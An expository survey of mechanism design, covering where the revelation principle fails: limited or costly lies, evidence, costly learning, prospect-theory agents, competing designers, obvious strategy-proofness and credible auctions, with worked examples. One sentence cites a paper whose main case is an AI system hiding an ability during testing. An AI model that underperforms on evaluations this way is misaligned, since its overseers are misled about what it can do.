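In *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (2019), Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub bound how much a seller can gain by asking customers to report their types. If customers can withdraw, an airline that knew each traveller's type could do no better than to charge each type its own best price, and an airline that has to ask can't earn more than that. If all types have values over the same range and the profit from each type is a concave function of the price, a single price earns at least half as much as charging each type its own best price.

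A single price, halfway between the seller's cost and the highest possible value, earns at least half of the best profit from every type. Profit from each type is a concave function of price and is zero at both ends of this range. The profit curve therefore lies on or above the straight lines from its peak to the two ends, and at the halfway price the line is at least half as high as the peak.

### Sequential screening as a static problem

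Even without withdrawal rights, we can describe the travellers' problem as a single choice. Buying a ticket at 1.75 with a refund of 1 is the same as paying 0.75 now for the option to fly later at a price of 1. The airline is selling options, and each kind of traveller knows at booking what each option is worth to them on average.

| Price of flying later | Value of the option to a leisure traveller | Value to a business traveller |
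|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

This is now an ordinary problem of selling different versions of a product to customers with different tastes. Business travellers pay the airline 0.75 upfront for the option to fly at a fare of 1, and leisure travellers pay 1.5 upfront for the option to fly at a fare of 0. Krähmer and Strausz proved in 2017 that every sequential screening problem has an equivalent static one of this kind, a result that Bergemann and Välimäki mention in their survey. Designers can therefore use standard techniques for static problems where the usual multi-period methods don't apply.

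Under the equivalence, the traveller still makes a second report by deciding at departure whether to fly. But the airline can predict how each kind of traveller will use each option, so it can treat that decision as a feature of the product.

### Learning by using

Agents may also learn their values only by using what they win. Bergemann and Välimäki's *dynamic pivot mechanism* adapts the VCG mechanism to this case, with new reports and new payments in each period.

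For example, Ana and Ben want an object that the seller can allocate either today or tomorrow. Ana values it at 0.5. Ben will find out tomorrow whether it is worth 1 or 0 to him, with equal probability, and everyone values tomorrow's gains at 0.9 of today's. Allocating it today gives an expected total value of 0.5. Waiting gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675, so the seller should wait.

Today, Ana and Ben each pay 0.05 for the delay they cause, since either would get the object immediately if the other weren't there. Tomorrow, Ben reports his value. If it is 1, he gets the object and pays 0.5. If it is 0, Ana gets it for free. Each expects to gain 0.175 in total, which is exactly what they add to the total value. Honesty is best for each agent in each period, whatever the others' current types are, as long as the others report honestly. Unlike in the one-period version, it isn't generally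 a dominant strategy.

*An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes* (Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh, 2018) gives a revenue-maximizing mechanism for advertisers who learn by advertising. Both the search engine and the advertiser see whether a user clicks on an ad, but only the advertiser sees whether the user buys something. Each advertiser knows its profit per sale from the start. One opening bid was enough when advertisers knew what a click was worth, but here they learn that privately over time.

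At the start, advertisers report their profit per sale and make an upfront payment, which can be negative. In every later round, they report their experience so far and may correct their first report. The search engine shows the ad with the highest *Gittins index*, a score that combines an option's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it. Suppose an ad is equally likely to earn 1 in every round or never earn anything, and each round counts for 0.9 of the one before. The average payoff is 0.5, but the index is 0.91, because the search engine can drop the ad after one failure or keep it forever after one success.

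To maximize revenue, the search engine calculates the index from virtual values. If profits per sale are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it treats a profit of 0.8 as 0.6 and a profit of 0.6 as 0.2. An advertiser's first report permanently fixes this ratio, so the first advertiser always counts at three quarters of its value and the second at one third. Later reports, including any correction of the profit per sale, change only the value to which the ratio applies. In each round, only the advertiser whose ad appears pays.

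Kakade and colleagues prove that the search engine earns as much as if it could see the sales itself. This is the most it could earn, because a search engine that saw the sales could still use any mechanism that works without seeing them. The result requires that an advertiser's first type doesn't affect how its later experience develops, and that the type and the experience enter its value separately, through a sum or a product. For instance, advertisers with higher profits per sale must not also improve faster at converting clicks into sales. The search engine must also commit to a long-term contract.

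Without a known probability model for what agents will learn, the designer has to explore and can't reach this benchmark exactly. Kandasamy, Gonzalez, Jordan and Stoica studied this problem in a 2020 paper on the VCG mechanism with unknown values, in which agents report how much they liked each allocation after receiving it. They measure how far total value, the agents' gains and the seller's revenue over *T* rounds fall short of what VCG would achieve with the true values. In the worst case, at least one of these three shortfalls must be of the order of *T*^(2/3), the same rate as for deterministic truthful auctions in which the designer learns the click rates.

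## Where the revelation argument breaks down

Travellers who learn more after booking need a chance to report again. But a single bid can also fail when agents know their values from the start and the designer keeps every promise. The revelation argument requires that the designer can work out which message each type would have sent, and that a false report never brings an outcome the agent could not have reached in the original mechanism.

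### Lies that only some types can tell

The usual argument assumes that every type can pretend to be any other. Green and Laffont (1986) dropped this assumption in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In one of their examples, an agent has one of three types and must name a type. The designer can choose *x* or *y*, and every type prefers *y*. The designer wants to give *x* to type 1 and *y* to the other two.

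| Real type | Can say | Should get | Says if only "3" earns *y* | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | *x* | 1 | *x* |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | *y* | 3 | *y* |
| 3 | 3 | *y* | 3 | *y* |

A truthful mechanism would have to give *y* to anyone who says 2, and type 1 would then say 2. Giving *y* only to those who say 3 works because type 1 can't say 3, but it relies on type 2 lying and saying 3.

Here the revelation argument would turn a report of 2 into 3, the message that type 2 used to send. Type 1 could never send 3, but it can report 2, so the direct mechanism gives type 1 a new option.

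Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules this out. Under this condition, an agent who can pretend to be another type can also send every message open to that type (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022, *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*). The example would meet the condition if type 1 could also say 3. But then type 1 could copy any message that type 2 sends, so no mechanism could give *x* to type 1 and *y* to type 2. Honest reporting would no longer be at a disadvantage, but only because the untruthful mechanism would fail too.

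The buyers in Parkes's auctions who can only shorten their reported stay meet the condition, since anyone who can claim a given stay can also claim any shorter one. The buyer who might leave before collecting a refund does not meet it, because that buyer could claim to be patient in the first hour but could not ask for the refund in the second.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a revelation principle for settings with several periods in which the agent can tell only some lies. The paper's main case is an AI system that can hide an ability during a test but can't fake one it lacks. In each period the agent reports its type, may then learn more, and chooses an action the designer may not see. Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of a mechanism in which the agent reports honestly and follows the designer's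 recommendations.

This doesn't contradict Green and Laffont, because Tian assumes that an agent who can imitate another type has all of that type's messages. Imitation must also be transitive, so that an agent who can pass for a second type can pass for any type the second can. This fails in the three-type example, where type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3. Transitivity is a natural assumption for abilities, since a system that can pass for a weaker one can also pass for one weaker still. It is less natural when agents can only exaggerate a little.

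### Lies that cost money

Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, studies lies that are possible but expensive. In his example, Beth buys a crate of produce from Pam, who can use dyes and scents to change how it looks and smells.

| Real state | Cost of looking fresh | Cost of looking decent | Cost of looking rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
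| decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale to Beth is worth 20 to Pam, and Beth wants to accept only fresh and decent crates. If Beth accepts every crate that doesn't look rotten, Pam spends 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and gains 10. If Beth accepts only crates that look fresh, Pam still gains 10 by spending 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but she won't disguise a rotten crate because making it look fresh costs 30. Beth then gets exactly the crates she wants, although Pam disguises every decent one.

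In the direct version, Beth accepts a crate that looks decent because Pam would have made it look fresh. This saves Pam the cost of the dye, but it also reduces the disguise a rotten crate needs from 30 to 10.

If Beth can adjust the price, she can fix this by paying 10 less for a crate that looks decent. Pam then still gains 10 from a decent crate but gains nothing from disguising a rotten one. The money Pam used to spend on dye now goes to Beth.

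But suppose a sale is worth 25 to the seller of a rotten crate, who has no other buyers, and 12 to the seller of a decent one. Accepting only crates that look fresh still works, but a price cut doesn't, because it would have to be at least 15 to deter the first seller and at most 12 to keep the second. Paying sellers to show rotten crates doesn't help either, since a seller can make a decent crate look rotten for free.

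Kephart gives the exact conditions under which a truthful mechanism can replace one that involves lying, whatever the preferences. If the designer can change payments but wants each type to gain as much as before, making one type look like another directly must never cost more than doing it in two steps. The example fails this condition because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30 directly, but only 20 in two steps (10 from rotten to decent and 10 from decent to fresh). If payments have to stay the same, the condition is stricter. Since a decent crate can look fresh at some finite cost, making a rotten crate look decent would have to cost at least as much as making it look fresh.

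Limited lies are the special case in which every lie has either zero or infinite cost. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) extend the conditions to signals that don't name a type. For example, when an employer looks at applicants' education, there is no obvious "truthful" level of education.

Without the revelation principle, the designer must work out which types should tell which lies. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) shows that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even when there are two outcomes and all types have the same preferences.

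### Evidence

Honesty returns if the designer asks for a claim and for evidence to support it. Suppose that the agent in the three-type example shows documents instead of naming a type, with the same limits as before. The designer offers these terms:

- claim to be type 1, show document 1 and get *x*;
- claim to be type 2, show document 3 and get *y*;
- claim to be type 3, show document 3 and get *y*.

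Type 1 can claim to be type 2 but can't show document 3, so all three types make honest claims. Strausz (2017) argues in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* that the revelation principle seemed to fail only because economists had treated evidence as a message. If an outcome specifies both what the agent gets and what it must show, the ordinary principle applies. Kephart points out that this doesn't make the designer's search any easier, because the designer must still decide which document each type should show.

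The repair also assumes that the designer can insist on particular evidence. Suppose a company wants to post northerners to the south and southerners to the north, but everyone would rather stay near home. Staff can prove where they come from with an identity card. If the company can insist on seeing the card, it offers a southern post for a northern card and a northern post for a southern card, and nobody can take the wrong offer. If staff can say that they have lost their cards, the company still has to post them somewhere, and people from whichever region it chooses will claim to have lost their cards so that they can stay near home.

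A fine for having no card would solve the problem. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) shows that control over evidence has no value when the rules don't involve chance and some outcome is the worst one for every type.

With two agents, the order of events can also matter. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) has an example that fits this dispute. Ana delivered two boxes of glasses to Ben. At least one box arrived broken, and Ana and Ben both know which. Ben owes Ana 1 unless both boxes were broken, and he can show the court only one piece of broken glass.

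The court can first ask Ana what happened. If she names one box as the only broken one, Ben can refute her with a piece from the other. Ana loses if Ben refutes her or if she admits that both boxes were broken. When only one box was broken, Ben has no evidence against an honest claim, so Ana wins. When both were broken, she loses even if she lies, because Ben can refute her.

If Ana and Ben have to submit everything at the same time, this doesn't work. Suppose both boxes are broken, and Ben says so and shows a piece from the first. Ana can claim that only the first was broken. The court would see the same claims and the same piece if only the first box was broken and Ben was lying. Whatever it decides, one of them can gain by lying. The revelation argument fails because the court can't carry out Ben's old plan of picking the right piece for each of Ana's claims. Only Ben can show the glass,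 and he has to hear Ana's claim before he knows which piece to show.

Bull and Watson prove that three stages are always enough. The agents privately report their types, each receives a private reply, and then they all show their evidence at once. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which the parties state their claims before they present evidence. One stage is enough if each type has some evidence that proves everything the rest of its evidence could prove. Ben would have such evidence if he could show pieces from both boxes.

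Several stages can help even with one agent. Suppose an employer pays a bonus of 1 to people who speak both French and Spanish, but has time to test only one language. If applicants choose the test when they make their claim, those who speak only French will claim both and choose French. The employer can instead hear the claim first and then toss a coin to choose the language. Someone who speaks only French but claims both will then pass half the time, and a fine of 2 for failing makes the lie unprofitable. *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2008) shows that an extended revelation principle holds when agents can send any combination of their messages, but that one stage is not enough when some combinations are impossible.

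### Paying to learn

The travellers in the airline example learned their values without effort. If agents must spend effort or money to learn theirs, a good procedure may spare some of them from doing so.

Suppose a seller wants to give an object to whoever values it most. It is worth 4 or 12 to Ana, who knows which. Ben can pay 1 to find out whether it is worth 0 or 10 to him. Each person's two possible values are equally likely.

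| Procedure | Welfare if Ana's value is 12 | Welfare if it is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana first; Ben learns only if her value is 4 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Ask both at once; Ben has learned | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Ask both at once; Ben has not learned | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

If Ana's value is 12, Ben's value can never exceed it, so the 1 he would spend to learn his value would be wasted. If Ana's value is 4, learning is worthwhile. Half the time the object goes to Ben, who values it at 10, and otherwise it goes to Ana, so the expected value after the cost of learning is 7 − 1 = 6.

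If the seller asks Ana for her value first, she does best by reporting it honestly. The seller charges her 5 if she reports 12. If she reports 4, the seller offers the object to Ben for 4, and Ana gets it for 2 if he declines. Ben pays to learn his value before deciding, because this gains him 2 on average, while buying without learning gains him 1. If Ana's value is 12, she gains 7 by being honest and 5 on average by reporting 4. If her value is 4, she gains 1 on average by being honest and loses 1 by reporting 12.

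The seller can't replace this mechanism with one round of sealed bids, because Ben planned to learn his value only if Ana's was low. The seller can calculate Ben's bid for him but can't learn his value for him. If Ben and Ana report at the same time, Ben has to decide whether to learn before her report is known. Myerson's revelation principle for several periods still applies. The seller takes Ana's report, tells Ben whether to learn, and then takes Ben's report.

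Asking Ana first adds *c*/2 to welfare when Ben's cost of learning, *c*, is at most 1, and 1 − *c*/2 when it is between 1 and 2, so the gain is largest at a cost of 1. There is no gain when learning is free, because Ben may as well learn before bidding, or when it costs more than 2, because he shouldn't learn at all.

A single renter who can pay for a test drive before bidding gains nothing from extra rounds, because the renter already knows the whole menu and there are no other bidders to learn about. In general, though, Bull and Watson note that multi-stage procedures are necessary when agents take costly actions that nobody else can take for them. Searching for evidence is another such action. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study an agent who knows her type but must search for evidence to prove it.

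### Agents who distort probabilities

When an agent is indifferent between two messages and picks one at random, the direct mechanism replaces them with a single report that leads to the same mixture of outcomes. An agent who maximizes expected utility values the mixture at the average of the two messages' values, so the replacement doesn't matter to that agent. Many people don't evaluate risks this way. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992, describes people who overweight some probabilities, underweight others, and treat gains and losses differently.

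In *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, Phade and Anantharam (2021) show that the revelation principle fails for agents who follow cumulative prospect theory. In their example, a designer chooses one of three options for two players, who always get the same result. Each player is eager with probability 1/8, fearful with probability 3/8, or moderate with probability 1/2. An eager player would gain a great deal from option *c*, and a fearful player would lose heavily from it. For a moderate player, *c* is worth 5.816 for certain, *a* is an even chance of 13.616 or nothing, and *b* is an even chance of 8.616 or 3.8.

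The designer wants to choose *c* if either player is eager, and otherwise to choose *a* or *b* with equal probability. To do this, the designer gives each moderate player two messages, "moderate, *a*" and "moderate, *b*", and the player picks one at random. If both players are moderate, the designer chooses the option they both named, or tosses a coin if they named different ones.

| Moderate player's message | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* | Chance of *c* | Value to the player |
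|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moderate, *a*" | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5.8243 |
| "moderate, *b*" | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 5.8243 |
| "moderate", with only one such message | 7/16 | 7/16 | 1/8 | 5.6993 |
| "eager" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.816 |

The third row is an even mixture of the first two, but the player likes it less than either. If moderate players have only one message, they would rather claim to be eager. The designer could try to prevent this by changing what happens when both players are moderate, but an honest report would still be worth at most 5.7993.

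The players are willing to reveal their types, but they need to know how their own coin has fallen before they face the gamble. Phade and Anantharam therefore let the designer send the first message. In this *mediated mechanism*, the designer tosses a coin for each player, privately tells each one the result, and then asks for their types. A moderate player who hears "*a*" faces the gamble in the first row and reports honestly, and one who hears "*b*" faces the gamble in the second. Phade and Anantharam prove that such a mechanism can achieve any Bayesian equilibrium outcome, with players reporting their types honestly regardless of the message they receive.

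In a mediated mechanism, each player still makes only one report, but the designer has to choose what to tell the players before they report. The rental lemma doesn't need mediation, because a single renter who faces fixed rules knows exactly what each plan will lead to, so there are no probabilities to distort.

### Designers who don't know the distribution

In the first-price auction with two bidders and evenly spread values, the seller made honesty a best choice by charging the winner half of their report. Suppose instead that values tend to be high, so that the chance of a value below *z* is *z*³. Bidders then bid three quarters of their values. If the seller still charges half the report, Ana, with a value of 0.8, gains 0.3 by reporting 1 and only about 0.2 by being honest. The rules of the first-price auction work under both distributions because the bidders adjust their bids.

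This seller can switch to a second-price auction, which works for any distribution, but some designers have no such alternative. Whitmeyer gives an example that could describe a delivery company. A new driver, Ben, is either experienced or a beginner. The company and its dispatcher, Ana, each get 1 if an experienced driver is given a large van or a beginner a small one, and 0 otherwise. Ben always wants the large van. In some years 80% of new drivers are experienced, and in others only 20% are. Ana knows which kind of year it is, but the company doesn't.

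If Ana chooses the van, it suits the driver 80% of the time in either kind of year. A truthful direct mechanism can't guarantee this. Ben's report is useless because he would say whatever got him the large van, and Ana has only one type, so she has nothing to report. The company can therefore guarantee only 50%, by tossing a coin.

The revelation argument fails here because the designer has to work out what Ana would have done. That depends on the kind of year, which the company doesn't know. If the company counts the kind of year as part of Ana's type, she can report it and the argument holds.

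Feng and Hartline introduced a measure of this loss, the *revelation gap*, in 2018. It applies when a designer must choose one mechanism for a whole class of distributions. For each distribution, the designer divides the mechanism's result by the best result possible for someone who knew that distribution. The lowest of these ratios is the mechanism's score. The revelation gap is the best score any mechanism can achieve, divided by the best score a truthful one can achieve. In the example, letting Ana choose gives a score of 0.8/0.8 = 1 and tossing a coin gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the gap is 1/0.625 = 1.6. Whitmeyer notes that later work by Feng and colleagues found a gap for sellers who want to maximize revenue.

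The owner in the three-day rental didn't need the distribution to replace daily bids with one.

### Competing designers

An agent who deals with several designers knows what each of them is offering, but these offers are not part of its type. A designer whose rule uses only reported types therefore can't respond to the other designers' offers.

Suppose two owners rent out vans, and each rental costs the owner 1. There are three customers, and everybody knows that each values a van at 5. Their type reports contain no information, so an owner who asks only for types can only set a price. If both charge 5, each expects to serve half the customers, for a profit of 1.5 × 4 = 6. But an owner who charges 4.9 would get all three and earn 11.7. The owners keep undercutting each other until the price is 1.

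Now suppose each owner also asks the customers what the other one charges. The owner charges 5, unless at least two customers name the same lower price, in which case the owner matches it. No single customer can change the price by lying, so honesty is a best choice. An owner who drops this rule and simply charges 4 still gets only half the customers, because the other owner matches the cut, and earns 4.5 instead of 6. Prices of 5 can therefore last. (The customers could also all name a price of 1, so the arrangement has a bad equilibrium too.)

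The revelation argument would replace each customer's message with the one they send in equilibrium, which is that the other owner charges 5. The new rule gives the same outcome as long as nobody changes anything. But it no longer responds to a price cut, so cutting the price becomes profitable.

Adding rivals' offers to the report is hard because a rival's rule may depend on what customers say about the first owner's rule. In 1999, Epstein and Peters constructed a set of messages rich enough to describe such rules. A designer who faces competition can also benefit from telling agents different things in private, which doesn't help a lone designer who controls the outcome and deals with agents who maximize expected utility.

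Work by Peters and by Martimort and Stole in the early 2000s shows that when several designers deal with a single agent, each designer can simply offer a menu. The menu may have to include entries that no type chooses unless a rival designer changes its offer. An owner who builds a single-bid auction by copying only the schedules that renters choose would leave those entries out.

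## What a single sealed bid gives up

If the seller keeps every promise, Ana, Ben and Cleo can bid for a painting with one sealed bid each and get the same result as in an ascending auction. With bids of 7, 5 and 2, the painting sells for 5 either way. Yet sellers rarely use the sealed second-price auction, as *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) points out, while ascending auctions are common. Switching to a single sealed bid preserves the outcome and keeps honesty a best choice, but it can make that choice harder to recognize. Bidders may also have to trust the seller more, communicate more, and reveal more about themselves.

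### Seeing that honesty is best

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if every agent has a dominant strategy. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed a stricter test. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where the agent could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent always has such a strategy.

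Suppose the seller runs an ascending auction in which bidders who quit can't return. Ana values the painting at 7. At a price of 4, she gains 0 if she quits and at least 0 if she plans to stay until the price reaches 7. Once the price is above 7, she can't gain anything by staying, and quitting guarantees her 0. So she can decide at every price without thinking about what Ben and Cleo will do.

The sealed auction fails the test. If Ana bids 7, she might lose and gain 0. If she bids 9 and the others bid nothing, she gets the painting for free and gains 7. She can see that 9 is the worse bid only by comparing the two bids against each combination of bids her rivals might make.

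| Highest rival bid | Ana's gain from bidding 7 | Ana's gain from bidding 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when an agent can recognize it as dominant without making this comparison. Such an agent knows which outcomes each choice might lead to, but not which outcomes of different choices would result from the same moves by the other players. It can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price one, since in both a bidder either wins and pays no more than their own bid or loses and pays nothing. But overbidding can be profitable in a third-price auction. If Ana's rivals bid 8 and 3, she can win the painting for 3 by bidding 9.

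A renter who deals with the owner alone loses nothing. Under fixed rules, each opening bid leads to one schedule, so its best and worst results are the same, and the honest bid passes the test.

### What people do in experiments

In 2015, Li ran an experiment with 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. Half the groups bid for money prizes in ten sealed second-price auctions, and half in ten ascending ones. They then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the top bidder had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that amount on top of the second-highest bid. Finally, groups shared out four small prizes in a random order of priority, either by submitting ranked lists or by picking in turn.

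| Task | Measure | Sealed | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | Average error in the second-highest bid | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | same | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 1–5 | same | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction, rounds 6–10 | same | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Sharing out prizes | Games with the wrong outcome | 36% | 7% |

The error is the distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. It was large in the early sealed auctions compared with the roughly $4 an honest winner could expect to gain. In the prize task, the most common mistake was to list the second-best prize first. An honest list is a dominant strategy there, but not an obvious one, because it might bring only the third-best prize while the swapped list might bring the second-best. Li repeated this task with 404 other students, who played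 once for prizes twelve times as large, and the gap remained at 40% against 8%.

But sealed and ascending auctions differ in several ways. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated Li's auctions in Berlin and added intermediate formats. In one, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock carry them out. This auction isn't obviously strategy-proof, since the bids are fixed before the clock starts. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the results. Watching the clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the two original formats. Bidding live on the clock, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed another 12%, too little to rule out chance. The remaining almost 40% came from seeing rivals drop out, which shouldn't matter to bidders who know their own value.

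Those shares describe bidders who had already played a few rounds. In the first round, people who bid live on a clock bid much closer to their values than people who submitted sealed bids, perhaps partly because ascending auctions are more familiar. Li's original comparison is therefore more relevant to someone who enters only one auction of this kind.

Zhang suggests that a clock helps because bidders compare neighboring bids. Staying in from 5 to 6 changes Ana's result only if her last rival quits in between, so she has one case to consider. With a sealed bid of 7, she might compare it with every other number. But the stricter test, obvious strategy-proofness, also seems to matter separately. In an experiment by Bó and Hakimov that Zhang reports, people who already picked objects one at a time played honestly 75% of the time, and 98% of the time once the procedure was obviously strategy-proof.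 They did not end up with better objects.

Li's test also leaves out some kinds of difficulty. As Zhang points out, a Sudoku puzzle passes it because there are no rivals and the right answer is always at least as good as a wrong one, yet the right answer can still be hard to find.

A seller who needs sealed bids can still show bidders a clock afterwards, or explain the rules in terms of one. Pycia and Troyan (2016), in *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, note that a direct mechanism is easier to understand as a step-by-step game that proxies play on the agents' behalf. Simply announcing that honesty is best may not be enough. Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that Google wrongly claimed this about its early advertising auctions, so bidders have some reason to doubt such announcements. (Language models benefit from the clock too. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering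 Simplicity*, tested four models that made mistakes in sealed auctions, and all four bid closer to their values on a clock.)

### Revealing a type gradually

The ordinary revelation principle fails for obvious strategy-proofness because it turns an ascending auction into a sealed one. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski developed a replacement in which agents reveal their types a little at a time. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) state that any rule with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism also has one in which agents take turns giving answers that narrow down their types. For example, Ana might first say that her value is above 1, then above 2, and so on.

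The conversion starts by making every answer public. An obviously dominant strategy remains obviously dominant, since the agent was already comparing best and worst cases over everything the others might have done, and knowing more only removes some of those cases. The designer then replaces each answer with the set of types that would have given it, and deletes any answer that no type would give. An agent who reports that its type is in one of these sets is therefore making a choice it already had.

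The designer can't combine all these steps into one. If Ana had to give her exact value at the start, she would be choosing a number without knowing the others' answers, and she would again have to compare bids of 7 and 9.

Mackenzie (2018), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, calls procedures of this type *round table mechanisms*. His version applies even if agents forget what they did earlier, as a firm might when it sends a different representative each time. If the rule involves chance, the designer can draw one round table mechanism at random before anyone speaks. He also shows that a deterministic rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism if and only if it has a round table mechanism that is strategy-proof in the ordinary sense.

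The two notions coincide at a round table because everyone hears every answer. The others could respond to Ana's honest answer in the way that is worst for her, and to her lie in the way that is best for her. Ben's foolish plan of watching Ana's hand was a reaction of this kind. A dominant strategy must do at least as well as any other even against such reactions, so it passes Li's test.

For some problems, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can ask only a few kinds of question. Li proves that when each agent either wins or doesn't, as in a single-object auction, every such mechanism is essentially a clock auction, possibly with a different clock for each agent. Pycia and Troyan show that in a wide range of problems without money, an agent whose turn it is can either claim one of several outcomes for certain or pass in the hope of something better later.

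Requiring obvious strategy-proofness also rules out some mechanisms that work with sealed reports. Suppose a seller auctions a bottle of wine and then a violin, and Ana would like both. While the price of the wine is below her value, the worst outcome of staying in is winning neither, and the best outcome of quitting is getting the violin for free. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that with two or more goods, no obviously strategy-proof auction always gives each good to the bidder who values it most while charging losers nothing, even if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its parts. Median voting with three or more voters can't be made obviously strategy-proof either, because the first voter can't be sure that an honest vote will affect the result.

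The size of the loss depends on the problem. *New Constructions of Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli, Meier and colleagues, 2023) studies how to divide identical jobs among *n* machines so that they finish as early as possible, when only each machine's owner knows its speed. If each machine has two possible speeds, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism can find the best allocation. If each has three, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee finishing in less than about √*n* times the shortest possible time, which is about ten times as long for 100 machines. Li notes that in auctions of several goods, posted prices are obviously strategy-proof and can secure at least half the best possible expected welfare, provided that the goods are substitutes and bidders' values are independent.

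### A seller who invents a bid

In the sealed auction, Ana pays the second-highest bid, but she never sees it. After opening the envelopes, the seller could falsely tell her that somebody bid 6.99. Ana would pay 6.99 instead of 5, and nothing she observed would contradict the claim. If she expects this, she will treat the auction as one in which the winner pays their own bid, and bid less than 7.

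Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism *credible* if the seller can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no bidder could detect. The sealed second-price auction isn't credible, but a first-price auction is, because Ana knows what she bid and can check that she pays exactly that.

An ascending auction can also be credible. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 8. When Ben quits at 5, only Ana is left, and the seller knows only that her value is between 5 and 8. If the seller pretended that a rival was still bidding until the price reached 6, Ana would buy with probability 2/3, so the seller would earn 4 on average instead of 5. If Ben had quit at 3, the seller would have earned more on average by pretending that a rival was still bidding until the price reached 4. The seller can remove that temptation by starting the auction at 4, which is also the revenue-maximizing minimum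 price.

In the sealed auction, by contrast, the seller learns exactly how far she can raise the price. Once she has read Ana's bid of 7, she can raise Ana's price to 6.99 without any risk of losing the sale.

Akbarpour and Li show that, among auctions that maximize revenue when values are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, none is static (each bidder acts only once), strategy-proof and credible at once. Among these auctions, only the first-price auction with a minimum price is static and credible, and only the ascending clock auction with a minimum price is strategy-proof and credible. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites the second result among the advantages of clock auctions.

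Li's 2017 paper reaches a related conclusion without assuming that the designer wants revenue. Suppose the designer deals with each agent in private and can make only promises whose breach that agent could detect. The designer can then promise never to charge Ana more than the price she accepted, but can't promise to charge her the second-highest bid, because she doesn't see the other bids. Li proves that a designer can implement a rule with such promises if and only if the rule has an obviously strategy-proof mechanism.

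Publishing all the bids doesn't solve the problem if the seller can submit fake ones, since online bidders may be unable to check that their rivals exist. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) use cryptography instead. Each bidder first puts down a deposit and sends a *commitment*, an encrypted message that fixes the bid without revealing it. The seller passes on all the commitments, and the bidders then reveal their bids. The seller can't invent a bid of 6.99 after seeing Ana's 7. Planting many fake bids beforehand and revealing only the most useful one doesn't help either, because any bidder who doesn't reveal a bid loses the deposit, and the seller can't keep it. For many common distributions of values, this two-round auction is strategy-proof and credible and maximizes revenue.

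The rental is safer than the sealed auction for the painting because the owner has no rival bids to invent. If the owner publishes the table of schedules, the renter can look up every payment. The renter would also notice if the owner broke a promise about Wednesday's price.

### How much an agent has to say

A single bid must contain everything the designer needs to play the agent's strategy. This is no extra burden for a lone renter. The 30-day rental could go in about two billion ways, and picking out one takes 31 yes-or-no answers, which is about as much as the renter would have said by bidding every day. When the bid is a number on a fine scale, a sealed bid is much shorter than bidding in stages. A bid between $0 and $150 in steps of 25 cents takes ten yes-or-no answers, while in a clock auction the same bidder could have to say 600 times whether to stay.

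A single sealed bid can require agents to report much more when one agent's answer depends on what another has said. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a trip, and there are 1,024 possible routes. Ana would enjoy only one of them. Ben likes some and dislikes the others, and would rather stay at home than take a route he dislikes. If they take turns, Ana can name her route in ten yes-or-no answers, and Ben can then accept or reject it in one. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both. If they have to report at the same time, Ben must give his opinion of all 1,024 routes, because Ana might name any of them. With 2ᵏ routes, taking turns requires *k* + 1 answers, while reporting at the same time requires 2ᵏ + *k*.

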